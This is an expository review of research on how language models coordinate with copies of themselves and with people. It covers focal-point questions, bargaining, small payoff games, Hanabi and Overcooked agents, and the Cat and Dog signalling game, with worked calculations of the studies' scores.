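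Aharon and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 sort the answers by what makes them stand out. An option can be the only one with some property, the only one without it, the middle of a range, or an extreme. In Nottingham, people's choices fell into every category except "the only one without it", while the choices of the larger GPT-oss, which represented the models in this comparison, clustered in the middle category. The sorting depends on GPT-5.2's judgement, but it fits the scores, since a model that looks for the centre of a list would miss Saturday night and Florida.

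### Mixing the two groups' answers

One test in the study is relevant to mixed pairs. Aharon and colleagues drew 50 human answers and 50 from a mix of answers from humans and the larger GPT-oss, and compared the two samples' indices. The table shows how much the mixed sample's index differed from that of people alone on the coordination questions.

| Prompt given to the model | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
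|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| Choose the odd one out | +0.01 | −1.04 |
| Consider four kinds of prominence | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| Answer as a local person | −0.09 | −0.49 |

Mixing in the model's answers lowered agreement in Nottingham whatever the prompt. We can go further and estimate how often a person would have matched the model. If the mixture was half human and half model, two answers drawn from it are both human a quarter of the time, both from the model a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. Therefore

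mixture's index = ¼ × people's index + ¼ × model's index + ½ × mixed-pair index.

With the basic instructions, the people's index in Nottingham was 2.18 and the mixture's was 0.87 lower, or 1.31. The table doesn't include the model's own index, but on average it can't be below 1, the value random choice produces. The mixed-pair index was therefore at most 2 × 1.31 − ½ × (2.18 + 1), or 1.03. At best, then, a person paired with GPT-oss would have matched it about as often as by random choice. If the model agreed with itself more often than random choice would produce, as it almost certainly did, the mixed pair did worse. These figures are rough because the samples are small.

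The odd-one-out prompt removed the whole deficit on the Amsterdam questions and made it larger on the Nottingham ones. This fits the results of Bardsley and colleagues, whose Amsterdam students coordinated on the odd one out while the Nottingham students chose the favourite. A model that always looks for the odd one out plays like the Amsterdam students, so it would be a good partner for them but a bad one for the Nottingham students.

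### What closes the gap

The prompt about local culture helped the models most. For the coordination questions, it placed the model in Nottingham, described its partner as another human from Nottingham, and asked for the option that the two of them would like as people from there. The Amsterdam version differed only in the city. In Nottingham, Llama's coordination score rose from 2.50 to 2.66 and Qwen's from 2.14 to 2.31. In Amsterdam, Llama reached 2.59 and Qwen 2.80, far above the people's 1.85. With this prompt, the mixed group of models also matched or outscored people in both cities. The odd-one-out prompt and the one about four kinds of prominence did little for that group overall.

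The local prompt worked almost perfectly on the question about days. The models chose Saturday night nearly every time and scored 4.74 out of 5. People also favoured Saturday night, so a pair made up of a model and a person would have gained too. The prompt didn't help with the five place names, where the models still failed to settle on Florida. With high reasoning, it could also mislead the models. The larger GPT-oss often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest, a local football club, won the English league that year, and it chose red from a list of colours because that is the club's colour.

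The prompt changes the place, the partner and the request to consider what people would like, all at once. When Ballestero and colleagues changed only the description of the partner, from another LLM to another person, their models' agreement hardly changed. This suggests that the place or the request about what people would like caused most of the gain here, although the two experiments used different questions. Aharon and colleagues caution that such a gain means a model fits one population better, not people in general.

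The calculation for mixed pairs also applies to the local prompt. The mixture's index in Nottingham was 2.18 − 0.49 = 1.69, so the mixed-pair index was at most 1.79, and it was 1.20 if the model agreed with itself as often as people agreed with each other. Both values are below the 2.18 for two people, so even the best prompt for Nottingham left a person better off with another person.

### Why more reasoning did not help

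GPT-oss can reason at a low, medium or high level, so Aharon and colleagues tested whether more reasoning improved its answers. They found no clear benefit, and in some settings more reasoning lowered the score. The larger model often wrote longer, more elaborate arguments that ended with an arbitrary choice, such as the first option in a list that the experimenters had shuffled.

Models often justified this choice by assuming that another LLM would also take the first option. Aharon and colleagues call the rule largely uninformative. It makes some sense for a model, though, because the models were not told that the options might be shuffled. If both partners had the same list, the first option would be a unique and obvious choice, and copies with identical prompts would match every time. The rule fails when the lists are in different orders or when the partner is a person, since people rarely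 use it.

This habit can also raise the models' scores. If a model always took the first of five options, two answers drawn from its 90 would come from the same order about a third of the time, and would then always match. Otherwise they would match only if the two orders happened to begin with the same option, a one-in-five chance. The agreement rate would average about 0.46, giving a normalised index of 2.30. That is higher than the 2.18 that the people in Nottingham achieved by coordinating, even though the model's choices wouldn't depend on what the options were. The published scores don't separate this sort of agreement from agreement about the options themselves, so it may account for part of the models' lead when picking.

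Models commonly choose by position. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that on multiple-choice questions, the Llama and ChatGPT models in its sample chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last. Two models with different position biases would tend to choose different options even from identical lists. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in models, reports that neither warning a model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason step by step removes the bias.

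Prompts about what people find prominent had a similarly narrow effect in a task closer to real use. Aharon and colleagues showed models terrain maps from 65 real searches for missing hikers and asked for the point where searchers had found each hiker. Four prompts told the model to consider human movement and landmarks, and the best of these reduced the average error by only 11 metres overall. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker was near a feature such as a trail junction or a shoreline, the error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. GPT-5.5 made that judgement after seeing where the hiker was, so a search team could not use it to decide in advance whether the prompt would help.

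### The Bargaining Table

The 28 questions are pure coordination games, but in the Bargaining Table the partners also compete. Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer (2020), in *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance*, had 93 students at a university in Israel play it on a nine-by-nine board. One player has a blue square on the board and the other an orange one, and around them lie one to eight discs worth different numbers of points. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two squares. If they assign a disc to the same square, that square's owner gets the disc's value. If they disagree, each loses 20 per cent of that value.

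With five discs, each player can choose among 2⁵ = 32 assignments. If both choose the same one, the result is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who then changed the assignment of one disc would either incur a penalty or lose a gain. The most prominent rule gives each disc to the nearest square. Two players who followed this rule on the experiment's ten boards would earn 52 points each.

A selfish player has a reason to depart from the rule. Suppose your partner gives you a disc of value *v* with probability *p*. Claiming it has an expected value of *pv* − 0.2(1 − *p*)*v*. Giving it up has an expected value of −0.2*pv*, because you incur the penalty whenever your partner also gives it up. Claiming is better when *p* is more than 1/7. Because the penalty is so small, a selfish player can do better by claiming even a disc that the partner will usually want to keep.

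Aharon and colleagues gave the boards to GPT-oss as text, with the coordinates and value of each disc, and asked it to assign every disc. They scored its choices against the students' recorded choices. The table shows the points over all ten boards when different players take the blue side and a student takes the orange side.

| Blue player | Blue's points | Orange's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
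| Student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Nearest-square rule | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Adaptive program | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

The students on the orange side earned 4.1 points more against GPT-oss than against other students, and GPT-oss earned 5.3 points more than a student in its place. It behaved much like a cooperative player and left few discs in dispute. But the simple nearest-square rule did better for both sides, so the model's success didn't require much insight into people.

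The partner's points matter as much as a player's own. The player that claims every disc, for example, earned the most for itself but left the student with a loss. Mizrahi and colleagues' adaptive program uses a student's taste for sharing to estimate how likely the student is to follow the nearest-square rule, then either follows the rule too or claims everything. It earned more than the students did, but its partners earned 11.6 points less than they would have with a student in its place.

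The model's size mainly affected its partner's score. With no special instructions, the smaller and larger GPT-oss models each earned 28.5 points as blue, but the student playing orange earned 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger. More reasoning again made no consistent difference. When Aharon and colleagues told the larger model to maximise its own payoff, it earned slightly less.

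Aharon and colleagues describe the results as pairs of a human and a model, but no student played against GPT-oss. The students had made their choices years earlier, against other students, and saw no results until they had finished all ten boards, so they couldn't learn how the model plays or respond to it. A student who knew that the partner was a program might claim more discs, or trust it to follow the nearest-square rule and claim fewer, and either change would alter both players' points. The recorded choices show how the model does on ten fixed boards against students from one university who don't adapt to it.

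## Payoff games between copies: matching the partner and taking different roles

On the Bargaining Table, one of the two players must give up each disc. Copies of a model face the same difficulty in much smaller games with simpler arithmetic. Researchers usually analyse these games, like the number game, through their Nash equilibria. A strategy can be a fixed choice or a set of probabilities over the possible choices, and every finite game has at least one equilibrium when players can use probabilities.

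### Three small games

In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, uses these payoffs:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
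| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt has two equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium has the higher payoff, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

In battle of the sexes, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which choice is better. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together, though one would rather watch football and the other ballet.

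| | Football | Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Meeting at either event is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses their own favourite with probability 10/17, or about 59 per cent. The couple then meet only 48 per cent of the time and earn an average of 4.1 points each, less than the 7 that the partner who prefers the other event gets when they meet.

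In an anti-coordination game, the players earn something only by choosing differently, as in the divergence games described earlier.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here the players are in equilibrium if one takes A and the other B, or if both toss a coin.

### Thirteen models and their copies

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 language models on these three types of game and four others: pure coordination, chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In chicken, each player prefers to hold firm, but the worst outcome comes when both do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the public goods game, each player can contribute to something that benefits both.

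The prompt told each copy that its partner was the same model. The copies played a single round without exchanging messages. The researchers rotated the option labels so that a model that habitually picked the first option would not appear to be coordinating. Each copy saw the payoffs, was told to maximise its own reward, and gave a probability for every option. The researchers calculated the pair's expected joint payoff from these probabilities. The games had between two and ten options, and the study included about 53,000 plays, some of them in team games.

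The score compares the pair's joint payoff with three reference points. A score of 0 is the joint payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, meaning the worst one in which both players follow the same strategy. The best joint outcome in the table scores 1 and the worst scores −1, with values in between scaled proportionally. With the payoffs above, the reference points are:

| Game | Score −1 | Score 0 | Score 1 |
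|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3 (one hunts each) | 4 (both hunt hare) | 8 (both hunt stag) |
| Battle of the sexes | 0 (apart) | 8.2 (each picks their favourite 59% of the time) | 17 (together) |
| Anti-coordination | 0 (same option) | 1 (both toss a coin) | 2 (different options) |

In the stag hunt, two players who each toss a coin earn 4.5 points between them on average, which gives a score of 0.13. A score above zero is therefore not enough to show coordination.

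Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome, a score of 1.00, in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in pure coordination, the stag hunt, chicken and anti-coordination, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three.

The other 11 models were small open models, and their results were much more uneven. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt and the public goods game. But in anti-coordination, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in battle of the sexes, so its copies nearly always chose different options. The number of options made little difference, and the larger open models were not consistently better than the smaller ones.

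Scores dropped sharply when the open models played in teams of two or three interchangeable agents, with two teams in each game. The researchers left out Gemini and GPT because of the cost. In one team game, both teams earned more when they split their choices between the options in similar proportions. With two options, eight of the 11 models scored below 0 in this game. Gemma 4 e4B scored 0.13, but fell to −0.12 with three options. With three options, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type of game.

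Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that teams are harder because an agent has to predict how several others will divide themselves rather than one partner's choice. A team of three can split between two options in four ways and among three options in ten.

### Why copies match easily and yield badly

Two copies that each pick heads with probability 0.9 match 82 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example. They score 0.64 in a pure coordination game with two options and −0.64 in the anti-coordination game.

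More generally, if two copies match with probability *m*, they score 2*m* − 1 in the two-option coordination game and 1 − 2*m* in the anti-coordination game. Copies with the same choice probabilities match at least half the time, so they can't score below 0 in the coordination game or above 0 in the anti-coordination game. Any preference they share for one option, however arbitrary, raises their coordination score and lowers their anti-coordination score by the same amount.

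In battle of the sexes, two copies' result depends on which rule they share. If both follow the rule "choose football", they always meet and score 1, although one earns only 7 points. If both follow "choose my favourite", they always miss each other and score −1. The copies reason identically in both cases, but "my favourite" refers to a different event for each. Copies that think only in terms of their own favourite do best by choosing it half the time, which earns them 4.25 points each and a score of 0.03.

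Sinishaw and colleagues relate their experiment to superrationality, which Douglas Hofstadter described in *Scientific American* in 1983. A player who knows that their partner reasons exactly as they do can predict that the partner will make the same choice. In the stag hunt, this rules out the outcomes where the hunters choose differently. The payoff is 4 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare, so each hunts stag. The same argument leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

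In the anti-coordination game, fixed choices fail for the same reason as with the deterministic copies described earlier. A superrational player would therefore toss a coin, which earns half a point on average and scores 0. Three Gemma models scored below −0.5, which in a two-option game means that the copies chose the same option more than three-quarters of the time. The models didn't have to produce random choices themselves, only write down 50 per cent for each option. They had the information that their partner was running the same model, but their answers didn't reflect what this implied.

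### Knowing about the copy or simply resembling it

Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that current models can partly use their knowledge of a shared identity in games where this means matching their partner. Their design can't establish that, because every model was told that its partner was a copy. A model that always goes for the highest payoff in the table would score 1 in the stag hunt whatever the prompt said about its partner. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would also have needed to test copies that were told nothing about their partner, or pairs of different models. In Ballestero and colleagues' naming questions, describing the partner as a copy changed agreement by at most two points.

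In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models play 50 rounds of battle of the sexes, choosing between opera and football, against copies of themselves and against each other. When the models answered without reasoning first, copies of three of the four matched in nearly every round. They nearly always met at the opera, player A's favourite, although player B's prompt showed a higher payoff for B at football. Eleven of the 12 pairings of different models also met mostly or entirely at the opera.

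Pairs of different models have no shared identity to reason from, so a common habit is enough to explain this result. Opera was also the first option listed, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos note that they can't distinguish a preference for the first option from a tendency to favour player A. When the models reasoned step by step, player B began to insist on football, and three of the four models coordinated less well with their copies.

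Cooperation between copies in the prisoner's dilemma can similarly depend on what the options are called. The three larger models cooperated in every round, both with copies and with each other, when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed them "Circle" and "Square" without changing the payoffs, copies chose the cooperative option only 36 to 52 per cent of the time.

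GPT-5.6 Luna's result in anti-coordination is harder to explain by similarity. A score of 0.86 in a two-option game means that the copies chose differently 93 per cent of the time. Two copies with the same probabilities can't do better than 50 per cent, so something must have distinguished them. The most likely explanation is that the researchers queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If each prompt included the player's number, both copies could reason identically and still choose differently by following the rule "Player 1 takes the first option and Player 2 takes the second".

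This fits poorly with Sinishaw and colleagues' explanation that the scores were low because the copies had no player number or other signal to break the tie. If the prompts did contain player numbers, the weaker models failed to use a clue that the stronger ones used.

### Repeated play, with models and with people

When people play battle of the sexes repeatedly, they often take turns, going to football one time and ballet the next. With the payoffs above, each then averages 8.5 points per round. Akata and colleagues tested whether language models would do the same. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played ten rounds with each other and with simple programs. The prompt called the options J and F and listed the choices and points from all previous rounds.

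Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched its copy in 60 per cent of the rounds. It matched a program that alternated between the two options, their stand-in for a human player, in only 50 per cent, because it chose its own favourite every time. Rewording the prompt or changing the payoffs didn't make it alternate. Yet when asked to predict the program's next choice, GPT-4 was right from the fifth round onwards, or from the third when it was only watching the game.

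The researchers therefore told GPT-4 to predict its partner's choice before making its own, which they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 then began to alternate from the fifth round and matched the program in 80 per cent of rounds. Their chart of all the pairings shows that this gain depended on which player GPT-4 was. When GPT-4 was player 2 and the program was player 1, the prompt lowered the match rate from 50 to 30 per cent.

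When both copies had the new prompt, they matched in every round but didn't take turns. They chose player 1's favourite all ten times, so player 1 earned 100 points and player 2 earned 70. Taking turns would have given them 85 each.

Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play ten rounds of battle of the sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told them that their partner could be a person or an artificial agent, but it was always GPT-4. Some people played the plain version, and others played a version that predicted their choice before making its own. In battle of the sexes, people matched the predicting version more often and scored more points. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two sides cooperated slightly more often when GPT-4 predicted first, but people's scores didn't differ significantly. People were also more likely to think that the predicting version was human.

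These results show that people do better with one version of GPT-4 than with the other. No two people played together, so the results don't show whether either version was as good a partner as another person would have been.

### Newer models in the same game

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still uses the failure of GPT-4, a 2023 model, to take turns as the main example of how models behave in coordination games. Affonso tested 25 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with the same prompt structure and payoffs for battle of the sexes. Their coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. But those rates pool six games, including one in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so they don't show how the models did in battle of the sexes.

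In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played the game for at least 200 rounds in each of 20 runs. They always matched in rounds 190 to 200, with or without the instruction to predict first, so they had settled on an equilibrium by then.

The copies still seem to have had trouble taking turns. In another test, the prompt described a cooperative pattern, apparently turn-taking, and told each copy to expect the other to follow it. The copies scored 0 per cent for following the pattern, and predicting the partner's next choice didn't help. They scored 100 per cent with a planning method, in which the model guessed the partner's strategy for the whole game and simulated future rounds before choosing. The 0 per cent score is puzzling if the pattern was turn-taking, because a pair that always chose the same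 event would still match it in every other round.

None of these newer experiments paired a person with a model in battle of the sexes. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) has the comparison group that Akata and colleagues lacked, since its 234 participants played against either GPT-5.2 or another person. However, these participants played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the difficulty is trusting a partner who could gain by defecting.

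## The light-bulb signalling game: when copies do not share a convention

Two copies naming a city can match through a shared habit alone. Signalling is harder because one player knows something the other doesn't, and both have to give a signal the same meaning. Before capable language models existed, researchers saw this problem in agents that learned games by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by the score, and practised only with themselves.

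### Agents with private codes

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. A player can spend a token to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. There are too few tokens to describe every card, so good players read more into a hint than its literal content. For example, if a partner points out a single card, that card is probably safe to play.

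Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, trained ten agents separately with the same method. Each scored 20 or more in self-play, where an agent partners with itself. Scores fell sharply in cross-play, where the agents partnered with each other, because they had learned different codes. Some scored almost nothing with any other agent. One agent used colour hints to mean that the partner could discard the fourth card, while another used them to show which card to play.

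Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* and illustrated it with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and earn its value if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained with itself settles on one of the nine and earns 1 point in training. Two such agents trained separately match only about once in nine tries, for an average of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one whose value no other lever shares, so two agents that both look for such an option earn 0.9 every time.

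In other-play, the agent trains with a partner that sees the same game with its interchangeable parts relabelled at random. In Hanabi, for example, one player's red might be the other's blue. A code that gives red a special meaning then fails during training, so the agent doesn't learn it. The table shows average scores for agents trained with the standard method, with other-play, with an added task of predicting which cards are playable, and with both.

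| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Prediction exercise | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't predict the failure in cross-play. Other-play doesn't remove every arbitrary code. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works when the colours are relabelled.

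An agent can score well with agents trained the same way and still be a poor partner for people. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with an agent trained only in self-play. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training.

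### Collisions in the kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found the same weakness in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for each soup they serve. They compared agents trained with other agents to one trained with a program that imitated recorded human play. Sixty people each played five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitator earned significantly more points overall than the others, doing better in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

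In one kitchen, the cooks had to move around a ring. For any given part of the task, agents that had trained with other agents usually expected everyone to go in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no such preference, so the agents kept bumping into them until the people gave way. The gap between agents was smaller with real people than with a program imitating them, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people adapt. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) notes that programs imitating people are still a common substitute because tests with people are expensive.

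*OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that small variations could disrupt the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress, and some stood in a corner or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion. More varied training helps. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played with six kinds of agent and coordinated best with the one that had trained with varied partners in varied kitchens.

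### The rules of Cat and Dog

Another remedy is to train agents to rely only on what a hint literally reveals. If a partner says that a card is green, it is green, but a player can infer that it is also playable only if both players use a convention of pointing out playable cards. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) trained agents to interpret every past move as if a random player had made it, so that a hint carried only its literal content. These agents scored 20.92 in Hanabi without any conventions.

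The same paper introduced a small game called Cat and Dog, which *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) adapted for language models. Zero-shot coordination means playing well with an independently made partner at the first meeting, with no prior agreement. A wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They share every gain and loss.

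1. Alice moves first. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, both for free. She can remove the wall for 5 points, so that Bob sees the animal. Or she can bail, which ends the game with 1 point.
2. Bob sees whether the light is on, and sees the animal if the wall is gone. He can guess, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or he can bail for half a point.

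If Alice removes the wall, Bob is certain to be right and the pair earns −5 + 10 = 5 points. Using the light loses no points and could earn the full 10, but only if Alice and Bob use the same code. The payoffs are the same whether that code is "on means cat" or "on means dog".

Let *q* be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice meant it. If Bob always guesses, a signal is worth on average

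10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10.

This is more than 5 only if *q* is above 0.75, so signalling is Alice's better choice only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that Bob shares her code. The threshold is higher if Bob sometimes bails, and reaches about 81 per cent if he bails one time in five.

Bob's choice is different because, by the time he sees the light, it is too late to remove the wall. He compares the expected score from guessing, 20*q* − 10, with the 0.5 points for bailing, so he should guess whenever *q* is above 0.525. Alice needs more confidence than that to signal.

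Copies must be very consistent to pass the threshold. Suppose a model uses "on means cat" with probability *p* in either role and the opposite code otherwise. Two copies understand each other with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which exceeds 0.75 only if *p* is above about 0.85 or below about 0.15. A model that favours one code 80 per cent of the time would do better to remove the wall, even when its partner is a copy.

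### What the models did with the light

Hayler and colleagues gave each model the full rules and payoffs, told it that its partner would be independently made, and asked it to score well under those conditions. Most models scored less than the 5 points they could have guaranteed by removing the wall.

Gemini 3 Pro always used "on means cat", so it did well with its own copy and badly with models that used another code. In one game with Gemini 3 Pro as Alice and GPT-5.2 as Bob, Gemini acknowledged in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better and that 5 points were safe, but it chose the light, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 never considered bailing and reasoned that someone who deliberately turns on a light is giving a warning, so on must mean dog.

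Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 each played 100 games with a copy. Grok averaged −0.75 points and ended 53 per cent of its games with a score of zero or less. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50, with 9 per cent of such failures. If every failure was a wrong guess and Bob never bailed, simple arithmetic gives the rest:

| Model | Wall removed | Light read correctly | Light misread | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
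| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 44 | 53 | −0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 17 | 9 | 4.50 |

By this calculation, GPT-5.2's copies understood 17 of their 26 signals, or 65 per cent. That is better than chance but below the threshold, so a signal earned about 3 points on average, while removing the wall would have earned 5. Grok's copies did slightly worse than chance.

Hayler and colleagues gave models the same position 100 times and counted their choices. Grok, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, when playing Alice, turned the light on whether they saw a cat or a dog, so Bob could learn nothing from it. When playing Bob, Qwen3-Max-Thinking guessed cat when the light was on, so paired with a copy of itself as Alice, it would be right only when the animal was a cat.

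One plausible explanation is that turning on the light seems the natural way to report whatever animal is there. A copy that sees a cat settles on "on means cat", and a copy that sees a dog settles on "on means dog". Each code seems reasonable by itself, but Bob sees only the light, so he can't tell which code Alice is using. The copies in the game of professions and words had a similar problem, since each had information that the other lacked.

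Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the safe strategy, removing the wall as Alice and bailing as Bob if they saw only a light. More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often reasoned its way to a convention that its partner didn't share. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in none of its trials at low effort and in 74 per cent at high effort, while Grok 4.5 rose from 26 to 49 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed between 6 and 11 per cent, far below the older GPT-5.2.

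### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

A model that knows its partner is a copy has more reason to signal, since a code that seems natural to one should seem natural to the other. Hayler and colleagues tested this by adding to the prompt that both players were identical instances of the same model in different roles.

With the new sentence, the models signalled more often but no more clearly. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75 per cent of trials. It now did so in about 5 per cent, and otherwise turned the light on for either animal. If its copy then always guessed, the pair would average about a quarter of a point. The two small models that had played safely also got worse. The rate at which they removed the wall after seeing a dog fell from more than 95 per cent to around 50 per cent, and as Bob they guessed more often where they had previously bailed.

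Describing the partner as a copy barely changed how often models matched in the naming tasks, but here it substantially hurt their results. This is partly because the payoffs differ. In Cat and Dog, a player who wrongly trusts a copy gives up a guaranteed 5 points, while the naming tasks have no safe option to give up.

The argument from similarity is sound for a model like Gemini 3 Pro, which uses one code consistently. The other models acted as though they had such a code, but they didn't. They could have found this out by checking whether they would have used the light differently for the other animal.

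### Programs that one model writes twice

Hayler and colleagues also asked five models to write programs in advance that could play the game as either Alice or Bob. Each model wrote six programs. The table shows the average score when a program played with itself, with another program by the same model, and with a program by a different model.

| Author of the program | Itself | Same author | Different author |
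|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Every model wrote programs that worked almost perfectly when paired with copies of themselves, as the Hanabi agents had. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also used the same code in every program they wrote. The other three models sometimes used opposite codes in different programs, and Claude's programs clashed in nearly every pairing. The middle column is based on only three pairs per model, so the exact scores mean little, but one clash is enough to show that two programs from the same model can disagree.

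GPT-5.2 changed strategy with the format, usually removing the wall when it played move by move but relying on the light in nearly all its programs.

Copies can also get stuck by being too cautious. In 2024 Jakob Foerster, a co-author, posted a video of two driverless Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. Hayler and colleagues point out that such caution works well with human drivers who take the initiative. In this case a human and a copy do better together than two copies.

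A similar game has a narrow tunnel, with two players who start at opposite ends and have to swap places. One program by Claude Opus 4.5 made the player heading right give way, while one by GPT-5.2 made the player heading left give way. Two of the three pairs of Claude's programs got stuck.

### How wording and language change the code

Renaming the signals in Cat and Dog changed how the models played, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often. The two small models removed it less often, and Qwen3-14B bailed more often as Alice. Translating the whole game into German strengthened that effect. Grok and Ministral kept sending uninformative signals in every version.

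The programs show that many of the codes come from putting the signals and the animals in order and pairing the first signal with the first animal. Cat comes before dog in the alphabet, so with the order "on, off", on means cat. Other programs treated off as 0 and on as 1, which makes off mean cat. Strict alphabetical order gives the same result, since "off" comes before "on". In German the animals change places, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so two copies with the same sorting rule could disagree if one read the game in English and the other in German.

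Ordering gives models a much better focal point when there is only one obvious order, as with letters and numbers but not with on and off. In a game adapted from a miniature version of Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C, which the second player sees. B earns a safe 8 points, while A and C can signal the card, for 10 points if the second player understands. Again, two codes are equally good. Nearly all the programs used A for 1 and C for 2, and programs by different models averaged 9.53 points with each other. An agent that ignores the names, as other-play requires, would have taken the safe 8.

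Labels can also conflict with payoffs. In another game, one lever was worth 1.01 points and a different lever carried a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the lever worth more, while Claude Opus 4.5's chose the arrow in all six runs. Either rule would have worked if all the programs had followed it.

### Hint-Guess and human-like reasoning

The models did far better in Hint-Guess, where the signals have some meaning of their own. Two players, a hinter and a guesser, each hold a hand of cards such as 1B or 3C, and both can see both hands. Only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one card from their own hand, and the guesser picks the card they think is the target. Both earn 1 point if the guess is right.

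If the hinter holds a card identical to the target, showing it is the obvious hint. Otherwise, a card with the same number or letter may work. Sometimes the best hint has nothing in common with the target. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, and the hinter holds 1A and 3C. The hinter would show 1A if that were the target, so the guesser can take 3C to mean 2B. Linguists call this kind of inference, drawn from what the hinter chose not to do, an implicature.

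People averaged 0.75 points in an earlier experiment with this game, and the language models did about as well when they played move by move. Hayler and colleagues also tested four models in selected situations, including the kind in the example, with 12 games per model in each. In three of the four situations, the models always gave the hint that people would give. In the hardest one, which combined similarity with implicature, they did so 94 per cent of the time and won 92 per cent of the games. No person played with a model, so the similar scores show that models and people reason alike here, but only suggest that a mixed pair would succeed.

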